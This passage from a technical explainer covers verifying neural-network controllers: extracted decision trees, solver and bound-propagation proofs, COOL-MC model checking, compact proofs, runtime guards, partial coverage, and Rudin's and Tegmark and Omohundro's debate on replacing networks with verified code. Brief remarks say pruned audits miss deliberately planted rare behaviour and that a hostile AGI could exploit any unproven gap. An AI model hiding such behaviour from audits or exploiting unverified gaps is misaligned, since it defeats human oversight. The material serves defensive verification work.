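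Trustee's pruning has a similar effect. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smallest branches often reflect quirks of the training data, so an explanation of the model's main decisions can omit them. Pruning is reasonable in a search for shortcuts, which usually affect many inputs. But it is the wrong choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a controller ever does something dangerous, since a dangerous action on one input in 10,000 would be in one of the smallest branches, if it were in the tree at all. The same applies to rare behaviour that somebody deliberately planted in the network.

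A high-fidelity surrogate can therefore look acceptable when the network is not. Jacobs and colleagues make the same point about their own tool, where one confirmed shortcut proves that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't prove that it can. Auditors should also test the network for problems suggested by sources other than the program, such as the list of service conditions in the previous section. Searching for inputs on which the program and the network disagree also helps, as it did with the email network, because it can reveal what the program failed to copy.

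### The same omissions in a deployed program

If the program replaces the network, any of the network's behavior that it failed to copy is absent from the running system. An auditor relying on an automaton that correctly rejects 25.net would miss the email network's error. Deploying that automaton in place of the network would remove the error, even if nobody had discovered it.

The heart-disease figures from Craven and Shavlik show how the same tree can have opposite effects in the two uses:

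| Type of error | Share of patients | If the tree is used to audit the network | If the tree replaces the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's error, repeated by the tree | 13.9% | The auditor may spot it in the tree and can confirm it on the network | The error remains |
| The network's error, not copied by the tree | 1.6% | The tree hides the error | The error is gone |
| A new error made by the tree | 4.3% | The auditor may suspect the network but can clear it by running it | Patients get a wrong diagnosis |

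Replacing the network with an extracted program therefore removes faults only where the program copies the network imperfectly, and imperfect copying removes good behaviour as well. If a braking network has learned to respond correctly to a rare kind of skid, a small tree will probably lack that response too. Common faults usually survive. The tree for video streaming, for example, copied Pensieve's failure to choose the best setting.

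Engineers can check a small program for a particular unwanted action by reading every branch or by proving that no input in the verified domain leads to it. This is harder when the replacement is another neural network. Stanton and colleagues found that student networks often disagree with their teachers, so a student may well lose some of its teacher's rare behaviour. Its weights don't show which behaviour it has lost.

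## Getting guarantees for the network itself

An audit can find faults in a network but can't prove that it has none, and transfer arguments are often too weak to prove this either. For the drones, the bound on the networks' probability of collision was 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Engineers who must keep using a network can instead verify it directly, use an explanation to shorten the proof, run a verified program alongside the network as a guard, or accept proofs about only some of its decisions.

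### Solvers and bound propagation

A direct proof has to show that no input in a given set leads to an output in a set defined as unsafe. For a robot facing an obstacle, the inputs might be all sensor readings within a certain error of the true one, and the unsafe output would be "forward". *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two main methods.

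A solver can search the network for an unsafe output, much as Z3 searched the toy Pong tree. Any counterexample it finds comes from the network itself, so there is no need to replay it there. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case solving time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Vasic and colleagues wrote that encoding a network directly for a solver does not work for networks of any reasonable size, which was one of their reasons for extracting trees.

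Bound propagation passes ranges of values through the network, as Gallant's early check of extracted rules did. For example, an invented network has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(x − 0.5, 0), and the output h₁ − h₂. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 0.8.

1. Over the whole input range, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The output therefore lies between −0.5 and 1, which does not prove the property.
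2. Split the range at 0.5. In the lower half, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is 0, so the output is at most 0.5. In the upper half, the limit is still 1.
3. Split the upper half at 0.75. In both parts, the limit is now 0.75, which completes the proof.

The true maximum is 0.5. The limits are too high because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they vary separately, although both depend on x. Many modern verifiers therefore pass linear formulas through the network instead of ranges. In the upper half, the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so a verifier that keeps the formula does not need the second split. Larger networks can still require exponentially many splits.

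If the calculated range contains no unsafe output, the network is safe on those inputs. If every output in the range is unsafe, the network violates the property, and if only some are, the result is inconclusive. (The survey's formal definition counts only the second case as a violation. Anyone who took everything else to be safe would accept inconclusive results as proofs.)

In the survey's comparison, bound propagation scaled much better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. But the test networks were all fully connected ReLU controllers for tasks such as cart-pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Transformers are harder to verify because their attention calculations are not piecewise linear. Recurrent networks are also harder, since their actions depend on a memory and existing tools can't determine which memory states can occur.

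Most of these tools also check one decision at a time. A controller can pass every such check and still crash because small errors add up over a run. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods cover several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Checking several steps is harder, and there are no standard benchmarks for it.

Some newer methods try to map the whole region of inputs on which a network acts unsafely. On the VCAS benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the region. The approximate map helps engineers decide where to retrain the network or where a guard should take over, but it doesn't show that all other inputs are safe, because it misses nearly a tenth of the unsafe region.

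### Querying the network in every reachable state

If the environment has a finite number of states, engineers can include the network in the model without analysing its weights. The tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe does this in four steps:

1. Run the network in the starting state to get its action.
2. Add every state to which that action can lead, with its probability.
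3. Repeat this for each new state until there are no more.
4. Use Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM, to calculate the probability of the event in question.

The result is a Markov chain like the one in the drone study, but with the network's own actions instead of a tree's. The calculation therefore doesn't use a fidelity figure or random actions to represent disagreements between the tree and the network. It works with any architecture, as long as the network always chooses the same action in the same state.

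The number of states limits this approach. In one test, an agent had to avoid two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The positions of the agent and obstacles take six coordinates, which gives 10⁶ states. A model with every possible action had 119 million transitions, too many for the researchers' laptop. The chain, which included only the network's actions, had 29 million. Building it took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four. The tool also handled an 11 × 11 grid but failed at 12 × 12. Adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100.

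Engineers can study some unfamiliar conditions by changing the model. Gross, Jansen and colleagues checked how a network trained to drive a taxi would perform with fuel tanks of different sizes. They also considered a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge that can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At any of these levels, the model allows every action the network would choose at 8, 9 or 10, and the checker calculates the best and worst possible results. This is the kind of over-approximation described earlier, applied here to the network itself.

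The same tool can help explain a network. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes removing one input at a time from a network that chooses treatments, then recalculating the patient's probability of survival. The size of the drop shows how much the network's results depend on that input, at least in the model.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Dennis Gross, 2026) uses COOL-MC to check small networks that were written by a large language model instead of trained. The language model writes every weight from a description of the task. COOL-MC then calculates the probability that the network meets the requirement, and the language model revises the weights if that probability is too low. In all 18 runs, with two language models and three tasks, the first network already achieved the best possible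 probability. For one task, crossing a slippery frozen lake, that was 82.2%. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, and the language models often made counting errors while writing even these, so the method is far from producing large controllers.

Gross's results also show why the final decision should rest on the model checker's result. In another experiment, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then used a list of optimal actions to correct the weights, which raised the share to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Most of the earlier errors were in states that the taxi never reached, but at least one of the few remaining errors made it fail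 the requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1.

Gross also gave a third job to six networks written for two jobs. Four completed it with probability 1, and two with probability 0. The original check could not have revealed this difference, because its model ended after the second job.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Solvers and bound propagation don't use an explanation of how the network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation could make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

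Each network has a single attention head, and all 151 work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. This affects the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

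The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The explanation allows two kinds of shortcut:

- The head takes a weighted average over the four positions, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't mislead the network more than the worst of them could alone. The researchers therefore only need inputs with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. To show that the network is right on 10, 20, 50, 30, they check inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. They also assume the least favourable order. The number of cases is then roughly proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴.
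- Since attention falls so steeply, numbers far below the largest have little influence. The proof can treat them all as one worst case, which brings the number of cases down to roughly 64².

The researchers tried 102 variants. The table gives the average results for four of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
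| Small numbers treated as one worst case | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with less careful bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The second makes it only 16 times shorter again and loses 25 points. The last two rows differ because the cruder method lets the same number take different values in two parts of one calculation. Plain ranges have the same weakness in the invented example above.

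An unfaithful explanation can't make the result false. The mathematical part of the proof shows that, for any weights, a certain calculation on them never gives more than the network's true accuracy. The explanation only determines which calculation the researchers choose. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation uses the value that would reduce accuracy the most. Suppose the researchers claim that order doesn't matter and are wrong about one of the networks. The calculation then has to allow for large effects of order, so the proved lower bound is still correct but drops, perhaps to nearly zero.

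Unlike a compact proof about the network, a proof about an extracted program gives no sign when the program is unfaithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations as well as networks. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Several of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be higher for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption.

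The method may not extend to large networks. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, each of which has a simple main pattern and some small irregularities. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that all the irregularities combined in the worst way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This could happen in many more places in a deep network. The networks in the study also lack the layer normalisation and position-by-position processing of ordinary transformers.

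Like fidelity, the proved accuracy is only an average. At 95.3%, the network could be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the possible inputs, including any dangerous ones. The figure also holds only if all inputs are equally likely, so finding the accuracy under another distribution requires a new calculation.

### A verified program as a runtime guard

A runtime guard removes the need to prove anything about the network. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) extract a program, verify it and run it alongside the network so that the program can take over.

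Their main example is a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. From the network, they extract the program

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

where η is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular velocity. They then search for an invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every permitted starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, the program's action leads to another state in the set.

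The researchers describe the set by a polynomial inequality and use a solver to find the coefficients. If the solver can't find coefficients that work for the whole starting region, they extract a formula for a smaller part of it and repeat until they have covered the rest. For one version of the pendulum, the program needed three formulas, each with its own invariant.

At every step, the guard then does the following:

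1. It takes the network's proposed action and uses the equations of motion to predict the next state.
2. If that state is in the invariant, the network's action goes ahead.
3. If not, the guard uses the program's action instead.

The system starts inside the invariant. The network's action goes ahead only if it keeps the system there, and otherwise the guard substitutes the program's action, which does, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This would hold even if the network chose its actions at random, so the program's fidelity to the network affects only how often the guard intervenes.

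In the wet-road example, the guard would calculate where the car would be after one more step at the network's braking force of 0.3. If full braking could still stop the car from there, the network would keep control. Otherwise, the tree would brake fully. This lets the network brake more gently than the tree for as long as that is safe.

Zhu and colleagues tested guards on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven, the network never failed and the guard never intervened. The table lists five of the other eight.

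| System | Failures without the guard | Interventions in 5 million decisions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Four cars in a line | 8 | 8 | 3.17% |
| Eight cars in a line | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with 18 variables | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The guard prevented every failure. It increased running time by between 2.03% and 21.31% across the 15 systems. For the oscillator, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary, because the network's action would not have led to an unsafe state. For the eight cars, the guard often had to intervene several times in a row before the network could safely resume control.

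Engineers may see more interventions than these counts suggest. In a separate test of different polynomials, Zhu and colleagues report 40,542 interventions for the pendulum with a polynomial of the same degree, and they don't explain why the count is so much higher. A more complex polynomial reduced it to 30,787 because it allowed the network more freedom. But such polynomials take longer to evaluate, and for the eight cars, the search for one ran out of time.

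Guarding the network preserves more of its performance than replacing it with the program. On all 15 systems, the guarded network reached a steady state sooner than the program did alone. For cart-pole, the guarded network took 681 steps on average and the program took 1,913.

The guarantee depends heavily on the model of the environment, which underlies the proof and which the guard uses at every step. If the road is more slippery than in the model, the guard may let the network continue past the point where full braking could still help. Zhu and colleagues' model of the pendulum also replaces some terms in the equations of motion with polynomial approximations.

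The method can allow for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, if they stay within known limits. The researchers propose estimating these limits by fitting a normal distribution to observed disturbances. But a normal distribution has no maximum, so a gust could always exceed the estimated limits. The guard should also check every state that a permitted disturbance could cause, but the published algorithm checks only one predicted state.

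If the environment changes, engineers need a new guard but not necessarily a new network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the unguarded network failed 77 times. Building a guard for the heavier pendulum took 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of that size. The new guard intervened 8,748 times and prevented all the failures. But until somebody notices that the pendulum has become heavier, the old guard keeps running without a valid proof.

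### Verifying only some of the decisions

When none of this is possible for the whole network, engineers may be able to give some of its decisions to smaller models that they can verify. Brassart and Simon do this for yes-or-no decisions in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*. They train one or more very small networks alongside a large one. The system answers yes if any small network does, and otherwise the large network decides.

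Each small network has yes-or-no inputs, so engineers can convert it into a decision diagram, which is similar to a decision tree but more compact. They can then check exactly whether, for example, changing a person's gender ever changes the network's output. If it never does, and the network outputs yes for a person, then changing that person's gender can't change the system's answer either. When only the large network outputs yes, there is no such guarantee, and the system can flag the decision for human review.

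With one small network, the share of yes decisions that could be verified ranged from 75% on the COMPAS data to 94% on the Adult dataset. With three, it ranged from 87% to 97%. The system lost little accuracy compared with an ordinary network. With three small networks, its F1 score was the same on the COMPAS data and fell from 0.80 to 0.77 on data about the Titanic's passengers.

These percentages count decisions that engineers could verify if they managed to convert the small networks. For a network with ten hidden units, Brassart and Simon measured an average conversion time of 3.5 seconds with 15 inputs, 102.5 seconds with 20 and 2,693 seconds with 25. The Adult data have 113 inputs once encoded as yes-or-no values. Brassart and Simon report no conversion times for the networks they used on these data, but at this rate of growth the conversion would be infeasible. The 94% is therefore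 stronger evidence that small networks can make most of the decisions than that engineers can verify those decisions.

The guarantee also covers only people who receive a yes. If a bank uses such a system for loans, an applicant accepted by a verified small network can be sure that the answer did not depend on gender. Rejected applicants are the most likely to ask about this, but they have no such assurance, because the large network made the final decision and might have accepted the same application from someone of another gender. Brassart and Simon are working on extending the guarantee to both answers.

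A verified yes can also be wrong, and the large network can't override it. The researchers therefore penalised false yes answers more heavily in training, but when they set the penalty too high, the small networks almost always output no. The system flags a yes that no small network supports, whether or not the case is familiar, so Brassart and Simon are too generous when they write that it "knows when it doesn't know". If a small network outputs yes for an applicant unlike any in the training data, the decision goes through without a flag.

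### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | What is guaranteed | Main cost | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | The network has the property throughout the verified domain; claims about whole runs also need an accurate environment model | Time that can grow exponentially, or memory for every reachable state | Covered if they are in the verified domain, however rare they were in training |
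| Compact proof | The network is right on at least a stated share of inputs | Working out the mechanism first, and weaker bounds from shorter proofs | A new distribution needs a new calculation |
| Runtime guard | The guarded system never enters an unsafe state, whatever the network does | An accurate environment model, extra computing at every step and some unnecessary interventions | Unusual states inside the invariant are covered, but changed physics needs a new guard |
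| Partial coverage | Yes decisions by a verified small network have the proved property | Very small submodels, whose false yes answers the large network can't correct | Proofs about the small networks still hold, but the system does not flag an input for being unfamiliar |

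## Choosing a use and reviewing the safety claim

Direct proofs, compact proofs, runtime guards and partial coverage all let engineers keep using a network that nobody can read. Some researchers argue that, for important decisions, engineers should replace the network with something they can read or verify.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, who criticised ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, also objects more generally to explaining a network with a second model. If the explanation matches the network on every input, engineers can run it in place of the network. Otherwise it is wrong on some inputs, and users usually can't tell whether their case is one of them. Rudin concludes that if an explanation disagrees with the network 10% of the time, people should trust neither. Anyone looking for a fault also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

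If anything, Rudin is too generous in treating an explanation as correct in the 90% of cases where its outputs match the network's. The tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted from a VPN classifier matched all the classifier's decisions on the test data but pointed to the wrong bytes. Rudin's claim that an exact explanation makes the network unnecessary is less convincing, because an exact copy may be far too large to read and engineers may still prefer to run the network. Chang and colleagues, for example, converted networks into exact trees but used the trees only for the proof.

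Rudin wants people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. The CORELS algorithm found such a model for the Broward County data. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. These rules make about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. Judges could also see at once what such rules leave out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

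CORELS learned its rules from criminal records, without a network. Rudin's argument therefore supports running a readable program but not necessarily extracting one. Extraction is worthwhile when learning from the network produces a better program than learning directly from the data, as it seemed to in the heart-disease example. Some of the extracted tree's advantage in that example may come from the learning algorithm rather than the network. Rudin points out that the classic tree algorithms choose one test at a time and may use 200 conditions where five would do.

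### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

A more ambitious plan for replacement comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking and manipulating people. They would let networks learn but not run:

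1. A network learns to do the task.
2. People, with help from AI, write down the properties that the finished system must have.
3. An AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code.
4. An AI finds a proof that the code has those properties, and the code carries the proof with it.
5. The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any code that lacks one.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their plan on the assumption that networks are special only in how they learn. A small change to a network's weights changes its output slightly, so training can improve it step by step, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. After training, the network is just one of many ways to do a large calculation in parallel. They therefore expect verified code to perform as well as the network it replaces.

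They see two ways to produce the code. A language model could write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down a law of motion. They admit that this may not work until AI is as capable as a human, which may be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could recover the algorithm from the first model's weights, as Huang and colleagues later did for small transformers.

People would need to understand only the proof checker and the required properties, not the proof itself. Proofs can be extremely hard to find, but checking one is mechanical, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker that is only 300 lines long.

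"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that AGI can be reliably controlled only if its safety is proved. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a hostile AGI may find it. This argument is correct in principle if the property and the system are fully specified. But a proof can exist and be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

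### Would the program perform worse?

In Rudin's experience, readable models and other models usually differ little in accuracy when the inputs already mean something, such as a person's age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model. Many people expect a readable program to be less accurate. Rudin reproduces a diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which the models that are easiest to explain are also the least accurate, but she notes that it has no units and no data behind it.

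Rudin concedes that deep networks have a large advantage with images, although she thinks designers can make these networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. She also accepts that some high-stakes task may need a black box, but she had not come across such a task.

Tegmark and Omohundro support their reply with reasoning, not measurements. Even if every network has an equally good program, engineers still have to find it. Measured losses range from at most 2% for the internet-traffic trees to a near doubling of the error for the cloud formula, so engineers need to measure the loss on their own task, with the program in control.

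### What if there is no short program?

Nobody knows a short program for tasks such as translating text or recognising faces. Odense warns that a symbolic copy may be no more readable than the network, and that warning applies to these tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification.

They reply that verified code doesn't have to be short or readable, because one machine finds the proof and another checks it. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody could read the code, but it doesn't show that the conversion is possible. The code would still have to contain everything useful the network has learned, and an exact translation can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Some networks may also have no simple algorithm to recover, which is how Huang and colleagues explain most of their failed decompilations.

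Rudin faces a milder version of the problem. Finding the best small set of rules is computationally hard in the worst case, but CORELS did it in under a minute for the Broward County data. Readable models also take more of an expert's time, but she considers this a small burden compared with the harm a flawed model could do in a court or hospital.

### Can anyone write the property?

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes, and nobody knows how to express "don't harm humans" formally. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that provable safety can achieve a lot with properties that are easy to state formally, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

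Starting with simple properties is sensible, but even the property that a system opens only to valid credentials leaves gaps. A thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro also write that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock with that code could have the property and still be easy to open, because the code is easy to guess.

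Better tools for finding proofs would not remove this difficulty, which is just as serious for engineers who keep the network. Replacing the network with a program does make it somewhat easier to notice a missing property, because people can read a small program and see actions they forgot to forbid.

### Are imperfect explanations useful?

Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations is least convincing when engineers use them to find faults. In one of her own examples, John Zech and colleagues found that a network for reading x-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which described the x-ray machine, not the patient. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem, which implies that an inexact explanation can expose a serious fault.

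Auditors still have to confirm each suspected fault on the network itself, and Rudin is right that an inexact explanation can't show that the network has no faults.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) raises a different objection, which also applies to readable models. It concerns people who make the final decision with a computer's advice. A physician who can read a model's rules still has to work out which other diagnoses are possible and what evidence supports or contradicts each. In the experiments Miller reviews, people often accepted wrong recommendations or ignored correct ones, and explanations frequently made little difference. Some people became overconfident even when the explanation contained no useful information.

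Miller would rather have software give evidence for and against each plausible option than recommend one. His prototype for skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. For one type of skin cancer, it lists bleeding as evidence in favour and itchiness as evidence against. He admits that people may ignore this evidence too, and that many of the experiments tested ordinary volunteers rather than experts, on low-stakes tasks.

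His criticism doesn't apply to controllers that act without a person, and he still expects explanations to be useful for verification and regulation. But it means a hospital can't assume its physicians will catch a readable model's mistakes.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent results support parts of both positions. Grundner and colleagues (2025) improved a global climate model with a short formula, while Rajabpour and colleagues (2025) weakened the argument that programs work better than networks under new conditions.

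Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has worked only on a small scale. Huang and colleagues (2026) decompiled small transformers, and Hayes and colleagues (2026) described attention heads in Python. Both results are far from a large language model running as verified code.

The choice therefore depends mainly on the task. When a system's inputs are a few meaningful measurements, engineers should at least try to replace the network with the extracted program. For images and language, they will usually have to keep the network for at least part of the job and look for guarantees by other means.

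Rudin proposes two rules that would make developers try interpretable models. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She admits that this rule could discourage companies from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A developer who has already extracted a program would need to do little more than run it in the network's place and publish its accuracy.

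### Five questions about a safety claim

Whichever use the developers choose, a reviewer can check their safety claim by asking five questions:

1. Which system runs? The answer should identify the exact version installed and everything else between the sensors and the action, including any network that interprets camera images.
2. Which system did the engineers verify? The reviewer needs the full property and the name of the program or network that the proof is about. "Verified safe" is not a property.
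3. What links the two? If they are the same program, the engineers still have to show that the installed code behaves like the version they analysed. If one is a network and the other its extracted program, they need a transfer argument, such as a uniform error bound.
4. Over which inputs does the claim hold? A proof has a verified domain and a test result has a distribution, and the two may cover different situations.
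5. What happens outside them? A guard may take over, the machine may stop, or the system may simply carry on. The reviewer should also ask how anyone would notice.

If the engineers verified one system and installed another, and nothing links the two, the reviewer doesn't need to check the proof.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation guidance already contains a version of the third question. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model that engineers derive from it for the target hardware. In objective IMP-06 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA asks applicants to verify that any transformation between the two "has not adversely altered the defined model properties".

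To meet this objective, applicants should first list the properties they expect to preserve. EASA expects that they will need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, and that they will take account of stated tolerances. Another objective is to assess differences between the computers used for training and those used for verifying the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries. Applicants can skip this assessment if they verify all the properties on the target platform. EASA also wants robustness tests that include out-of-distribution cases.

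These objectives cover converting and optimising a trained model, not extracting a tree from a network. But a tree usually differs from its network much more than a converted copy differs from its original, so it should require at least as much evidence. Engineers who install the tree in the aircraft can treat it as the trained model and show that the installed code keeps its properties. If they install the network instead, a proof about the tree doesn't meet the objective, because nobody has shown that the network has the same property.

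EASA's conditions for AI-based tools are also relevant to extraction. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool might not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this standard, an extraction algorithm needs little scrutiny when engineers verify the extracted tree and run it in place of the network, because a bad extraction can't invalidate a proof about the tree itself. The algorithm needs far more scrutiny when they rely on the tree as a description of the network.

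Issue 02 is non-binding guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed successor, Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA accepted comments until 12 August, and Issue 03 was still a proposal as of the September paper. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act.

### Rewriting a claim

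Suppose a manufacturer claims, "The controller is verified safe because its extracted tree matches it on 99.5% of 10,000 test cases and never exceeds the limit."

The controller sends pressure commands to a pump, and the limit is 10 bar. The tree has a linear formula at each leaf. A solver has proved that the tree never commands more than 9.5 bar at any temperature from 0 to 80 °C and any flow from 0 to 50 litres a minute. Two commands match if they differ by at most 0.1 bar. The engineers drew the test cases at random from last year's operating records, all within those ranges, and did not use them to build the tree.

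The phrase "its extracted tree" obscures the answer to the reviewer's first question. It suggests that the controller is the network, but the proof is about the tree.

If the tree runs, the proof applies to the running system, once the engineers have shown that the installed code computes the same commands as the tree they analysed. They also need to decide what happens above 80 °C, where a formula might command more than 10 bar. The 99.5% plays no part in the safety argument, though it helps customers judge whether the tree will work as well as the network did. If the engineers add a shutdown, they can write:

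> The installed tree never commands more than 9.5 bar, which is below the limit of 10, when the temperature is from 0 to 80 °C and the flow is from 0 to 50 litres a minute. The pump stops if either reading is outside its range. The proof covers the commanded pressure, not the actual pressure in the pipe.

If the network is deployed instead of the tree, nobody has proved anything about its commands. It commanded at most 9.6 bar on the 9,950 test cases where it matched the tree, but the safety claim doesn't rule out commands of 12 or even 30 bar on the other 50. With 95% confidence, the network fails to match the tree, and so could command more than 9.6 bar, on at most about 0.63% of readings like those in the test. At one command per second, the test's mismatch rate of 0.5% would mean an average of 18 mismatches an hour.

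The manufacturer probably has better evidence than this. To compare the network with the tree, the engineers ran the network on all 10,000 cases, so they can simply look at its commands. If none exceeded 10 bar, they can be 95% confident that the network exceeds the limit on at most about 0.03% of such readings. This figure is about a twentieth of the one based on matches, and it doesn't depend on the tree at all. They can then write:

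> The network commanded no more than 10 bar on any of 10,000 readings drawn at random from last year's records. With 95% confidence, it commands more than 10 bar on at most 0.03% of readings from the same distribution. We have not proved a limit that holds for every reading, and we have not tested other operating conditions.

The tree stays 0.5 bar below the limit, so to extend its guarantee to the network, the engineers would have to prove that the two differ by at most 0.5 bar throughout the verified domain. The 50 mismatches don't show whether this is true, but the engineers can check their sizes. If any exceeded 0.5 bar, no such proof is possible.

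For a limit this simple, they could instead add a one-line runtime guard after the network that replaces any command above 10 bar with 10. This would keep the command within the limit at any temperature, whatever the network did, without the need to extract a tree.
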